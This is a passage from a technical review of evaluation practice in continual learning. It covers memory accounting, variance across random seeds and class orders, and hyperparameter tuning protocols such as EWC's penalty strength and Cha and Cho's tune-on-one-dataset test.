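| Stream | Plain replay | Best distillation method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new classes arriving in order | 64.9 | 64.0 |
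| ImageNet, new classes shuffled together | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| Landmark photographs in order of upload | 35.7 | 26.4 |

These accuracies are averages over all 20 steps. The allowance could explain the one-point gaps on ImageNet, but not the nine-point gap on landmarks. On landmarks, the final gap was 11.4 points with 40 iterations per step and 3.9 points with 400, which suggests that distillation does worse mainly because it gets too little training. Searching the memory did clearly worse than drawing images at random. Corrections to the output layer need almost no extra compute, but they gave no consistent gain.

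The design itself favors replay over distillation, because distillation makes up for missing old data and here no data is missing. The experiment shows that replay is the better use of limited computing time when all past data is available, but it doesn't show how the methods would rank for a learner that has to discard its data. Later work has kept the limit on computing and added others. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (2024) assumes that only a small part of the stream has labels. On a 20-task version of ImageNet with 10,000 classes, its full method reached an average accuracy of 16.82%, compared with 14.97% for replay alone.

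### One unit for images and parameters

Some methods avoid forgetting by saving a copy of the network after every task. Papers usually gave them the same image buffer as everyone else and did not count the saved networks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, converted both into bytes. For ResNet32, the standard network for CIFAR-100:

1. The network has 463,504 parameters of four bytes each, or 1,854,016 bytes.
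2. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, at one byte each, or 3,072 bytes.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives about 603 images per saved network.

For ResNet18 and full-size ImageNet photographs, the same calculation gives 297 images.

DER, a method that adds one network per task, ends a ten-task run with ten networks and 2,000 images, 23.5 megabytes in all. A method with one network could use the same space for 7,431 images. When Zhou's group made that exchange, iCaRL's average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 62% to about 70%. The table compares iCaRL, DER and MEMO, which is their own method and copies only the deepest layers for each task, under equal memory:

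| Benchmark | Images iCaRL may store | iCaRL | DER | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks | 7,431 | 70.94 | 71.47 | 72.37 |
| CIFAR-100, twenty tasks | 13,466 | 71.85 | 69.52 | 73.16 |
| ImageNet-100, 50 classes, then five at a time | 4,970 | 65.90 | 76.37 | 77.27 |

DER's published lead of ten points or more shrank to half a point in the ten-task test and became a deficit with twenty tasks, where each extra network takes up as much memory as another 603 images. The lead held on ImageNet-100, whose photographs each take up about 49 times as much space. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many stored images fit in the memory of one network, which depends on how the images are stored. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) used GDumb to study this and found that drastically shrinking the stored images, to fit more into a fixed buffer, raised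 final accuracy over earlier replay methods by between 6% and 67%.

Memory should also be counted for methods that store no images. RanDumb's shared table has 25,000 × 25,000 entries. At four bytes each, it takes 2.5 gigabytes, or half that if its symmetry is used, which is far more than the entire training set of MNIST (47 megabytes) or CIFAR-100 (154 megabytes). With 1,000 features the table shrinks to four megabytes, but accuracy on MNIST drops by 3.6 points to 94.7%. GDumb's smallest version, which stores 250 digits and a network of 260,000 parameters, needs about 1.2 megabytes and scored 97.2%.

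Pre-trained networks are even larger. The vision transformer in the experiments by Janson's group has about 86 million parameters, which take up as much memory as some 112,000 CIFAR images, more than twice the whole CIFAR-100 training set. This doesn't affect the comparison when every method uses the same network, as in those experiments, but it does when other methods start from random weights.

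Generative methods also use extra memory that a comparison can overlook. In the comparison by Hsu's group, generative replay needed a second network about twice the size of the classifier. A table that gives every method the same classifier and ignores the second network therefore lets generative replay train roughly three times as many parameters as EWC. Hsu's group counted that network, along with the two extra numbers that online EWC stores for every weight, which makes the totals about equal. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (van de Ven, Li and Tolias, 2021) gives its generative classifier about as many parameters as generative replay, so it has the same advantage over a single network. The generative classifier also needs computation at test time that a parameter count doesn't include. It draws 10,000 samples per class to classify an image, or 100,000 in total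 for a handwritten digit with ten possible classes.

### Replies to the baselines

The usual objection to GDumb is that it isn't a continual learner. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) calls it surprisingly effective but not a valid strategy, because the model never adapts and must train from scratch for each new task. This retraining also affects its speed advantage. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania report that GDumb trains in 60 seconds, compared with 449 for A-GEM, but a system that had to make predictions after every task would need a new training run each time.

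If a method with no continual learning in it wins a benchmark, the benchmark doesn't measure continual learning, even if nobody would want to use that method. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, who proposed GDumb, write that it doesn't solve the general continual learning problem, and Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, who proposed RanDumb, recommend against using it in any production system.

A second reply is that storing data may be impossible. Van de Ven, Li and Tolias mention safety, privacy and limited storage, and add that replay takes a lot of computation because it keeps retraining on old data. A hospital that may not keep patient images cannot use a buffer of 4,400 images, so the relevant baselines there are methods that store none, such as class averages on a frozen network.

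Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues argue that privacy is a poor justification for the small buffers most benchmarks allow. A rule that requires deletion also applies to the images in the buffer, and the learning algorithm should not choose whose data stays. Even deleting every image doesn't guarantee privacy, because researchers have reconstructed training images from a network's weights alone. Where the law requires a system to lose all trace of someone's data, the system needs to forget, and a method that prevents forgetting works against that requirement.

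## Repeated runs: random seeds and the order of classes

Many of the gaps between methods on continual learning benchmarks are only a few points. Such a gap is evidence of a better method only if it is larger than the variation from rerunning the same experiment with different random choices. Some of these choices affect training, such as the network's starting weights, the order of images within a task, and which images go into the buffer. Others change the benchmark, such as which classes share a task and which task comes first. One seed often sets all of them, so the "±" in a results table can mix variation from training with variation from the benchmark.

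The difference matters in practice because a user can retrain with new starting weights if the first set gives poor results, but usually can't rearrange data that arrives in an unfavourable order.

### How many class orders there are

Ten digits can stand in a line in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. Split MNIST cuts the line into five pairs, and swapping the two digits within a pair changes nothing, so the number of distinct class orders is

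10! / (2!)^5 = 113,400

Split MNIST's ten digits can be divided into five ordered pairs in 113,400 ways, which is the 945 ways of pairing the digits times the 120 orders in which the pairs can arrive. For N classes in K tasks of M classes each, the number is N! / (M!)^K, or about 10^92 for 100 classes in ten tasks. In the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, all pairs share two output units, so it also matters which digit of each pair goes with which unit, and there are about 1.8 million possibilities.

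Rebuffi and colleagues used ten class orders for CIFAR-100 because the dataset was small enough to repeat the experiment, but they mention no repeats in their description of the ImageNet version. Later researchers often used a single order. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* describes the custom of shuffling the classes once with NumPy's random seed set to 1993, so that every method gets the same tasks in the same sequence.

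Using the same class order makes papers easier to compare, but it cannot show whether one method would still lead under a different order. In the survey's ten-task CIFAR-100 test, DER reached a final accuracy of 58.59% and MEMO 58.49%. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, later ran both methods with three class orders. DER scored between 57.59% and 59.73%, and MEMO between 55.16% and 58.49%. MEMO's best score matches the survey's figure, so seed 1993 may have been the most favourable of the three for MEMO.

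### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from their average. The standard error measures how far the average of n runs typically lies from the average that infinitely many runs would give:

standard error = standard deviation / √n

Rebuffi and colleagues report standard deviations and van de Ven and colleagues report standard errors, so the "±" means different things in the two papers. More runs shrink the standard error towards zero but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged.

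In the comparison of test conditions by van de Ven's group, A-GEM scored 65.10 ± 3.64 on class-incremental Split MNIST over 20 runs. The standard deviation of a single run was therefore 3.64 × √20, or about 16 points. The same conversion for some of the group's other results gives:

| Method and test condition | Mean | Standard error, 20 runs | Standard deviation of one run | Standard error, 3 runs |
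|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM, class-incremental | 65.10 | 3.64 | 16.3 | 9.4 |
| Experience replay, class-incremental | 88.79 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Naive training, domain-incremental | 60.13 | 1.66 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| EWC, domain-incremental | 63.03 | 1.58 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Experience replay, domain-incremental | 93.75 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Three runs would be plenty to estimate the average score of experience replay, but far too few for A-GEM. If A-GEM's scores follow a normal curve, about one run in fourteen would beat replay's average, even though A-GEM's average is 24 points lower. Two labs that each ran A-GEM three times could easily publish averages 13 points apart.

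Each of the group's seeds also drew a new assignment of digits to tasks, so the 16 points include variation from both the random seed and the class order, and the two can't be separated using the table. Replay's results barely changed under the same kind of reshuffling, which at least rules out that some digit orders are impossible to learn.

A standard deviation from a few runs is a poor estimate. For normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation after three runs extends from about half the measured value to six times that value. After 20 runs, it extends from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the measured value. If a paper reports a standard deviation of "± 0.5" points from three runs, the true standard deviation could be 3 points.

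### Varying the seed and the order separately

To tell the two sources apart, an experimenter has to hold one fixed and vary the other. Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchAdaNet*, did this for a method that learns features without labels and stores no images. They ran 15 seeds with one class order, then five class orders with one seed, for a convolutional and a transformer version of the method. The table shows the mean and standard deviation in per cent, with the range in brackets:

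| Dataset and version | 15 seeds, one order | 5 orders, one seed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 65.9 ± 0.7 (64.8–67.0) | 67.1 ± 2.6 (62.9–69.7) |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 64.5 ± 0.4 (63.8–65.1) | 65.7 ± 2.4 (61.8–67.7) |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 22.3 ± 4.1 (17.9–28.5) | 30.5 ± 1.5 (28.8–31.9) |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | 32.0 ± 1.1 (29.3–32.9) | 35.4 ± 1.0 (33.9–36.6) |

On CIFAR-10, changing the order moved the score about four to six times as much as changing the seed. With the convolutional version on CIFAR-100, changing the seed moved the score more, so neither source of variation is always larger.

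The CIFAR-100 rows also show that a precise result from one class order can be misleading. For the transformer version, the 15 seeds run with the fixed order give a 95% confidence interval of 31.4% to 32.6%, but all five other orders scored higher than any of those 15 runs. Unless something else differed between the two experiments, the fixed order was unusually hard, and running more seeds with it would not have revealed this.

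Aouaidjia and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the CIFAR datasets does not depend on class order, because the standard deviation was below 5% of the mean. That threshold is generous, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies by almost seven points across class orders, while the paper's lead over the best earlier method that learns without labels is 0.3 points (65.9% versus 65.6%).

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, separated the effect of task order from that of the random seed. They generated 14 sets of six artificial tasks, in which a network sorts striped patterns into two categories. For each set they trained a baseline network, a second network with the same task order and a new seed, and a third with a new order and a new seed. Accuracy and forgetting both differed from the baseline significantly more in the third network than in the second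 (p = 0.012 for each, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference in about 1 in 80 experiments).

### All 90 orders of six classes

To make it feasible to run every class order, Lai and colleagues used only six classes from CIFAR-100, divided into three tasks of two. This allows 6!/(2!)^3 = 90 orders, and they ran all of them for each method. They did the same with six classes from ImageNet-R. They then compared the full set of scores with those an experimenter would get from running only seeds 0, 42 and 1993, a common choice.

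The table gives the lowest and highest final accuracy on the CIFAR-100 classes. Hide-Prompt is a prompt method like L2P, and RanPAC classifies with randomly expanded features from a pre-trained network, much as KLDA does. The last column is for EDGE, the group's own evaluation protocol.

| Method | All 90 orders | Three seeds | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.8–92.5 | 83.8–87.3 | 72.8–92.0 |
| Hide-Prompt | 72.5–91.2 | 79.7–90.7 | 73.0–90.8 |
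| RanPAC | 98.5–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 |
| EWC | 12.5–39.0 | 26.2–27.5 | 12.5–28.2 |
| DER | 16.8–45.5 | 24.2–34.2 | 26.4–41.3 |

The best and worst orders differ by about 20 points for the two prompt methods and by more for EWC and DER, while RanPAC hardly changes. EWC's scores on three seeds were within 1.3 points of each other, although its best and worst orders were 26.5 points apart. Judging by those seeds, EWC's worst case was also better than DER's, but its true worst case was lower. Each order has only one score, so these gaps also include some noise from the random seed.

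The differences are smaller with all 100 classes. For the twelve methods that Lai's group tested on full CIFAR-100, the gap between the lowest and highest of EDGE's three scores ranged from 0.4 to 8 points. A gap of 20 points therefore reflects the use of only six classes, where one pair of easily confused classes makes up a third of the test.

EDGE replaces the three random orders with an easy one, a hard one and a random one. To find them, Lai and colleagues use CLIP, a model that matches text with images:

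1. CLIP turns each class name into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists estimates how alike the two classes are.
2. For the hard order, an algorithm puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, into the same task, so that consecutive tasks have little in common.
3. For the easy order, it spreads similar classes over different tasks, so that consecutive tasks resemble each other.
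4. The experimenter runs the method on both orders and on one random order, then reports the mean and standard deviation of the three scores.

In the small experiments, EDGE usually came closer to the true extremes than the three seeds did, but it missed DER's worst orders by nearly ten points. On full CIFAR-100, the three seeds gave a wider range for the FOSTER method (48.4% to 51.5%) than EDGE did (49.2% to 51.2%).

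### How many random orders an average needs

Lai and colleagues also argue from theory that sampling class orders at random is impractical. They calculate that it takes about 20,000 random orders to estimate the average accuracy over all orders of 100 classes to within 0.1 (10 percentage points) with 95% confidence. If so, published averages over far fewer orders would be too imprecise to rely on.

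Their figure comes from a bound that grows with the number of possible orders. Let |Ω| be that number, ε the tolerance and δ the permitted chance of failure. Leaving aside a correction that is negligible here, their theorem requires

L ≥ ln(2|Ω| / δ) / (2ε²)

random orders. With |Ω| of about 10^92 this gives roughly 10,800, and a cruder approximation of |Ω| raises it to 20,000. The factor |Ω| enters because the proof limits the failure probability to δ/|Ω|, as if there were a separate claim to protect for every possible order. But there is only one claim, about one average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, gives

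L ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 185

whether there are 90 orders or 10^92. An opinion poll works for the same reason, since the sample it needs barely depends on the size of the country.

Even 185 is pessimistic, because the inequality covers the worst case, in which every score is either 0% or 100%. When the standard deviation is known, the required number of runs is about (1.96 × standard deviation / tolerance)². With the standard deviations from van de Ven's experiment, A-GEM needs about ten runs for a tolerance of 10 points and about 1,000 for a tolerance of one point. Experience replay needs about three runs for a tolerance of one point.

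A second theorem in the paper covers samples that include two known extreme orders. Lai's group say that adding these orders reduces the required sample size to about 50 when the extremes are 10 points apart. But if all scores lie within a 10-point range, a single run is already within 10 points of the average, so no further samples are needed.

The mean score over three randomly drawn class orders is unbiased, although it has been criticized as biased, because its errors average out over many repetitions. Any particular three orders can still give a mean that is far off, and if everyone uses seeds 0, 42 and 1993, everyone gets the same error. The standard deviation, however, is too low on average. Lai and colleagues describe the usual protocol with a formula that divides by the number of runs instead of one less, and with three normally distributed scores that formula gives on average only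 72% of the true value.

They are right that a few random orders will probably miss the rare bad ones. Three random orders have an 86% chance of missing the worst 5%, and an experimenter needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 1%. Lai and colleagues showed this in practice by running L2P on 600 random orders of the bird dataset CUB-200. Only six scored below EDGE's hard order (58.5%), and none scored above its easy order (72.3%). With EASE, another method that starts from a pre-trained network, four of more than 400 random orders fell below the hard order and one rose above the easy one. For someone who needs to know how badly a method can fail, EDGE's two chosen orders were about as informative as hundreds of random ones.

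### Whether three hand-picked orders measure the spread

EDGE uses the same three runs to find the extremes and to measure the typical spread, although these are different tasks. Suppose the hard and easy orders score k true standard deviations below and above the mean, and the random order scores close to the mean. The formula that Lai's group use then gives a standard deviation 0.82k times the true one. This estimate is correct only if k is about 1.2, but the algorithm looks for orders much further from the mean.

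The 600 runs on CUB-200 allow a rough check of EDGE's standard deviation. If accuracy is normally distributed, the lowest 1% of runs begins 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. If the mean is also near 65.4%, halfway between EDGE's two extremes, the true standard deviation is about 3 points. The two extremes and a middle score would give 5.6, almost twice as much. In the paper's main CUB-200 comparison, L2P has a standard deviation of 1.0 from three random seeds and 6.7 from EDGE, so using three seeds probably understates the spread by about as large a factor as EDGE overstates it.

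Scores across class orders are not quite normally distributed either. Lai and colleagues describe them as near-Gaussian, but they tested this after applying a power transformation fitted to make each method's scores as normal as possible. For L2P on CIFAR-100, the best exponent was almost 12, where an exponent of 1 would leave the distribution's shape unchanged. An exponent that large indicates a long tail of low scores, so the midpoint between the best and worst orders would be below the average.

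Results would be clearer if papers reported the hard and easy scores as a stress test and estimated the mean and standard deviation from random orders alone. This need not take much more computation, since five or six random orders described the full set of scores as well as EDGE's three did in the 90-order experiments.

### Why the order matters

The order of tasks affects the result even when training has no randomness. In the example with two weights, a and b, from the discussion of joint training, the error was (a + b − 4)² on one task and (a − 1)² on the other. Naive training from (0, 0) on the first task and then the second ends at (1, 2), with a total error of 1. In the opposite order, the same training from (0, 0) first moves the network to (1, 0). Training on the other task then raises both weights equally until they add up to 4, which puts the network at (2.5, 1.5), with a total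 error of 2.25.

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, worked out this effect for linear networks with any number of tasks. In their model, training on a task overwrites whatever the network had stored along the input directions that the task uses, and leaves the other directions alone. Two rules follow when the tasks are positively related on average:

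- The least typical task should come first and the most typical last, because the last task's overwriting then does the least harm to the others.
- Neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar.

In a simulated chain of five tasks, where each task resembles the next, learning the tasks in chain order was among the worst choices. Starting at one end, jumping to the other and then moving to the middle was among the best. The worst order had about seven times the error of the best. With another set of tasks, the order that finished with the lower error had above-average error until around the fourth task. Average incremental accuracy could therefore favour a different order from final average accuracy.

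Li and Hiratani then tested both rules on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using five two-class tasks from each and giving the network the task label. They measured similarity by training a network on one task and testing it on another. Orders that followed either rule did better than orders that reversed it, and better than the average random order. An earlier linear analysis, *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023), likewise found that the order with the least forgetting tends to put dissimilar tasks next to each other early in the sequence. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) compares random orders with two rules that choose tasks one at a time.

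Bell and Lawrence treated tasks as points separated by distances and found that the order with the longest total path caused the least forgetting, though they had predicted that the shortest would. On Split MNIST with random digit pairs and one shared output, forgetting was about 10 points lower on the longest path than on the shortest, and 5 points lower than on a random one. On their other three benchmarks, the longest path led to less forgetting than the shortest but was not significantly better than a random path. The gap between longest and shortest was smaller with ten CIFAR-100 tasks (3.5 points) than with five CIFAR-10 tasks (10.5 points), though the dataset changed along with the number of tasks.

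These results seem to contradict EDGE, whose easy order makes neighbouring tasks similar, but the experiments rearrange different things. Li and Hiratani change only the sequence of the tasks, whereas EDGE also changes which classes share a task, and does so in the class-incremental test. On Split MNIST, the first approach would reorder five fixed pairs of digits, while the second would also choose among the 945 ways to pair the ten digits.

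Lai and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle whether their rule holds, because its proof treats every term except the similarity between consecutive tasks as constant, although similarities between more distant tasks also change when the class order changes. The evidence for the rule comes from experiments in which most methods scored higher when consecutive tasks were more similar. Nobody has yet shown which orders are hard across all three test conditions, so an experimenter can't assume that any one order is hard for every method and test.

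### Comparing methods on the same orders

If some orders are harder than others for every method, researchers can remove much of that variation by running two methods on the same orders and analysing the differences. Here are invented scores for two methods on five orders:

| Order | Method A | Method B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 2 | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| 3 | 66 | 63 | 3 |
| 4 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
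| 5 | 68 | 66 | 2 |
| Mean | 68 | 66 | 2 |

Method A wins on all five class orders, by two points on average, and the five differences have a standard deviation of only 0.7. The standard error of the lead is therefore 0.7 / √5, or 0.3, so the evidence for A is strong. The methods' own standard deviations are much larger, at 4.5 and 4.7. If the runs were treated as two unrelated groups, the standard error of the lead would be 2.9, and the lead could easily be chance.

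In general, if the two methods have standard deviations s_A and s_B and their scores have correlation r across n shared orders, then

(standard error of the difference)² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 · r · s_A · s_B) / n

The gain therefore depends on r. In the domain-incremental rows of the earlier table, EWC leads naive training by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 2.3 when calculated from the published standard errors alone. If both methods ran on the same 20 digit assignments and their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would fall to about 1.0, and the lead would be fairly convincing. A table of separate means and standard errors doesn't include r, so readers can't do this calculation without the individual runs.

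Bell and Lawrence used paired tests, training on every route through the same task sets. They used a pilot study to choose the number of task sets in advance. This design let them detect differences of a few points with 10 to 20 task sets.

Pairing helps little when methods react differently to the same order. On class-incremental Split MNIST, A-GEM's standard deviation is 16 points and experience replay's is 0.9, so even with perfect correlation, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of more than 15 points. Using the same orders for both methods also can't make up for using very few orders. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win on every order about 25% of the time with three orders and about 3% of the time with six.

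## Re-tests that change how hyperparameters are chosen

Hyperparameters are settings the experimenter chooses, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the strength λ of a penalty like EWC's. The choice can change a method's score by more than the usual gap between two methods. Most machine learning researchers try many settings and keep the best. This is awkward in continual learning, because trying a setting means training on the whole sequence, and a continual learner can go through the sequence only once.

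### Tuning on the sequence under test

The usual procedure works like this:

1. List the candidate settings, for example ten learning rates.
2. For each one, train a new network on the whole sequence of tasks.
3. Test every finished network on held-out images from all the tasks, and choose the setting with the best result.
4. Train again with that setting on the same sequence, and report the test accuracy.

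*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) describes end-of-training tuning as the most common way to choose hyperparameters in the field. On Split MNIST, it lets the experimenter use 8s and 9s to choose λ, which sets how strongly the network protects its knowledge of 0s and 1s while it learns 2s and 3s. A real learner has not seen an 8 at that stage, and by the time it has, the training data for the 2s and 3s is gone, so it can't start again with a better λ.

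Holding back separate validation images for step 3 doesn't solve this. Van de Ven and Tolias argued in 2019 that the rule against revisiting old tasks covers validation images too. Their example was a method that corrects its output layer after each task using validation images from all tasks so far, which in effect form an extra memory buffer.

Lee's group considered another way around the problem, training one network per hyperparameter setting in parallel and picking the best one at the end. This needs only one pass through the sequence but a lot of memory. Thirty copies of the network that van de Ven's group used on Split MNIST would take up 57 megabytes, more than the whole MNIST training set, so a learner with that much memory could simply store every training image.

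Many researchers have also skipped the validation images and tuned directly on the test set. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) lists examples, including the papers that introduced BiC, DER and FOSTER. Van de Ven and Tolias openly did the same, reasoning that tuning on all tasks already broke the rule and that validation sets would add little. They ran each setting once, then ran the chosen one 20 more times with new seeds. The new runs removed any advantage from a lucky seed, but not from a setting that happened to suit those test images. The remaining advantage must be small on MNIST, because a score near 99% on 10,000 images has a sampling error of about 0.1 points.

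One can defend choosing hyperparameters by end-of-training performance as a way to measure each method's best result, since every method is tuned the same way. The comparison is fair only if this tuning improves every method by about the same amount.

### How strong EWC's penalty should be

EWC shows how much a score can depend on the hyperparameter search. Several papers, including one by van de Ven and Tolias, had reported weak results for it on Split MNIST, even when the model was told the task. Van de Ven and Tolias later got 98.64% with the task given, against 87.19% for a network with no protection against forgetting. They had searched a much wider range than usual of λ, which sets the strength of EWC's penalty, and selected a value several orders of magnitude larger than other researchers typically tried.

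One explanation for the large values of λ, the strength of EWC's penalty, is that the tasks are easy. EWC measures a weight's importance by the squared gradient of the network's predictions, and a network that has learned to tell 0 from 1 almost perfectly has tiny gradients. For a two-class task, the importance of a weight feeding one output unit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. At p = 0.9 this is 0.09. At p = 0.9999 it is about 0.0001, so λ has to be about 900 times larger to protect the weight equally well. A range of λ that suits hard tasks can therefore miss the useful values on Split MNIST.

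There is also an upper limit. Suppose that plain gradient descent with learning rate η trains the network, and that F is a weight's importance. The penalty (λ/2) · F · (θ − θ_old)² then multiplies the weight's distance from its old value by

1 − η · λ · F

at every step, leaving aside the pull of the new task. If η · λ · F is greater than 2, the distance grows with each step instead of shrinking, so the most important weight limits λ for all the others. Mai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*, ran into this problem with EWC++, a variant of EWC, on 20-task Split CIFAR-100. It needed a large λ to prevent forgetting, but the gradients exploded when λ was large enough, and it scored 3.7%, the same as naive training.

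The same wide search did not improve EWC's accuracy in the class-incremental test (20.01%), so it changes the conclusion about EWC only when the model is given the task identity.

### Five ways to measure importance

The original EWC paper did not describe in detail how to calculate the importance values, and came without official code, so other researchers wrote their own versions. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of them. All five estimate the same quantity, a part of what statisticians call the Fisher information:

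importance_i = average over old images x of Σ_y p(y | x) · (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²

The sum runs over the possible answers y, weighted by the probability that the network gives to each. The versions differ in which terms they calculate:

- "Exact" uses every old image and every answer.
- "Exact, 500 images" does the same for a random sample of 500 images.
- "Sampled" uses every image but draws one answer for each from the network's own probabilities.
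- "Empirical" uses only the correct answer for each image.
- "Batched" combines the gradients of 128 images first and squares the result.

Van de Ven suspects that the batched version is the most common, because two popular software libraries for continual learning, Avalanche and PyCIL, use it. He ran each version with 30 seeds and a wide range of λ on the task-incremental forms of Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10. The table gives the final average accuracy at the best λ for each version, with its standard error, and the training time on Split CIFAR-10:

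| Version | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 images | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Batched | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No protection | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

On Split MNIST, the exact and batched versions reach practically the same best scores, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) explain this kind of difference in *Fishers for Free?*. If one image has a gradient of +2 for some weight and another has −2, the average of the squares is 4 but the square of the average is 0. When the gradients of different images are unrelated, averaging 128 of them before squaring shrinks the result by a factor of about 128. A researcher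 who takes λ from a paper that used the exact version and puts it into code with the batched version would thus apply a penalty roughly a hundred times too weak, and might conclude that EWC doesn't work. For this reason, Van de Ven advises against copying hyperparameters from other papers.

The evidence that exact calculation is also better at its best λ is weaker. On Split CIFAR-10 the exact version leads the empirical one by 1.6 points, and van de Ven calls the differences on this benchmark significant. Based on the published standard errors alone, the uncertainty in that gap is about one point, so chance could explain it, though comparing runs with matching seeds might settle the question. His practical advice is sound either way, because exact calculation on 500 images took no longer than the batched version and scored at least as well on the harder benchmark. These results also rely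 on end-of-training tuning, since van de Ven searched for the best λ on the same sequence that the table reports.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Cha and Cho proposed to separate the two steps. Their argument is that a method's score should predict how it would do on a sequence that nobody has tuned it for, just as an ordinary classifier's score should predict how it does on new images. Their protocol has two phases:

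1. Choose two datasets with different classes, and cut both into tasks in the same way.
2. On the first dataset, draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method. These cover general settings such as batch size as well as the method's own.
3. Train with each combination on five class orders, and keep the one with the best harmonic mean of final accuracy and average incremental accuracy. (The harmonic mean is an average that stays closer to the lower of two numbers.)
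4. On the second dataset, train with the chosen combination on five class orders, and report the average.

The re-test covered nine class-incremental methods that start from random weights and six that start from a pre-trained network, in more than 8,000 runs. One pair of datasets was two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no class in common. The re-test also split CIFAR-100 and one of the ImageNet sets into halves of 50 classes each, then tuned hyperparameters on one half and tested on another, which sometimes came from the other dataset.

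Of the nine methods, DER, FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO enlarge the network as tasks arrive. This DER is unrelated to dark experience replay, which has the same initials. The FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO papers had each reported a small lead over DER. WA and PODNet are older methods that use stored images and distillation.

The table gives results for ten tasks of ten ImageNet classes, in per cent:

| Method | Average incremental accuracy, tuning classes | Average incremental accuracy, new classes | Final accuracy, new classes |
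|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 59.9 | 61.5 | 44.3 |
| iCaRL | 61.3 | 63.4 | 42.4 |
| BiC | 67.3 | 71.8 | 58.8 |
| PODNet | 68.7 | 71.8 | 57.5 |
| WA | 69.5 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
| DER | 72.9 | 77.1 | 70.2 |
| FOSTER | 72.0 | 68.4 | 61.5 |
| MEMO | 71.3 | 71.4 | 61.9 |

The table omits BEEF because its training error became NaN for some seeds. FOSTER and MEMO had higher average incremental accuracy than WA, BiC and PODNet on the tuning classes, but lower on the new classes. Most methods improved on the new classes, which were evidently easier. Cha and Cho conclude that the newer methods are significantly worse than the older ones in a new situation.

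That conclusion holds for FOSTER, which is 4.5 points behind WA, but MEMO's 1.6-point deficit could be due to chance, since there were only five class orders. The conclusion also depends on the measure, because in final accuracy FOSTER and MEMO are slightly ahead of WA, BiC and PODNet, and eight to nine points behind DER. On the two halves of CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO beat WA, BiC and PODNet by either measure, but did not beat DER. With a large first task on ImageNet, BEEF trained successfully and came within a point of DER.

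DER's lead is the more consistent result. DER had the highest final accuracy in nine of ten combinations of tuning data, test data and task sequence, and FOSTER beat it by half a point in the tenth. However, the comparison excluded the memory used by the network that DER adds for each task, so it doesn't show whether DER would still lead if all methods had equal memory.

Among the methods that start from a pre-trained network, Cha and Cho compared EASE, the most recent one that classifies by class averages, with the older RanPAC. EASE and RanPAC were about equal on the bird dataset CUB-200, on which Cha and Cho tuned them. With the settings chosen there, they scored as follows on ten tasks of twenty classes each:

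| Method | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.9 | 45.1 |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.9 | 51.6 |
| RanPAC | 79.6 | 66.1 |
| EASE | 62.0 | 49.3 |

RanPAC had the higher final accuracy in 15 of the 20 comparisons in Cha and Cho's tables. In the other five, its scores varied widely between class orders, with standard deviations of 16 to 32 points. This is surprising because its score hardly changed across the 90 class orders that Lai's group ran, but a method can be stable on one dataset and unstable on another.

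EASE depends heavily on its tuning data. On one half of ImageNet-R in ten tasks, it scored 63.4% with settings chosen on bird images and 78.3% with settings chosen on the other half of ImageNet-R. RanPAC barely changed, scoring 80.4% and 80.7%. EASE is therefore a good method only when similar data is available for tuning. End-of-training tuning does not show this difference in sensitivity.

Cha and Cho acknowledge that their protocol needs many training runs, that they tested only methods that may pass over each task's data repeatedly, and that they assume the user knows the number of tasks and classes in advance. The design has two other limits. They did not also run a full search for each method on the new dataset, so one can't tell how much of FOSTER's drop comes from the transfer of settings and how much from the new classes suiting it less. The result of each search also depends on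 which 30 random combinations were drawn, and averaging over five class orders doesn't reduce that dependence, because all five use the same draws.

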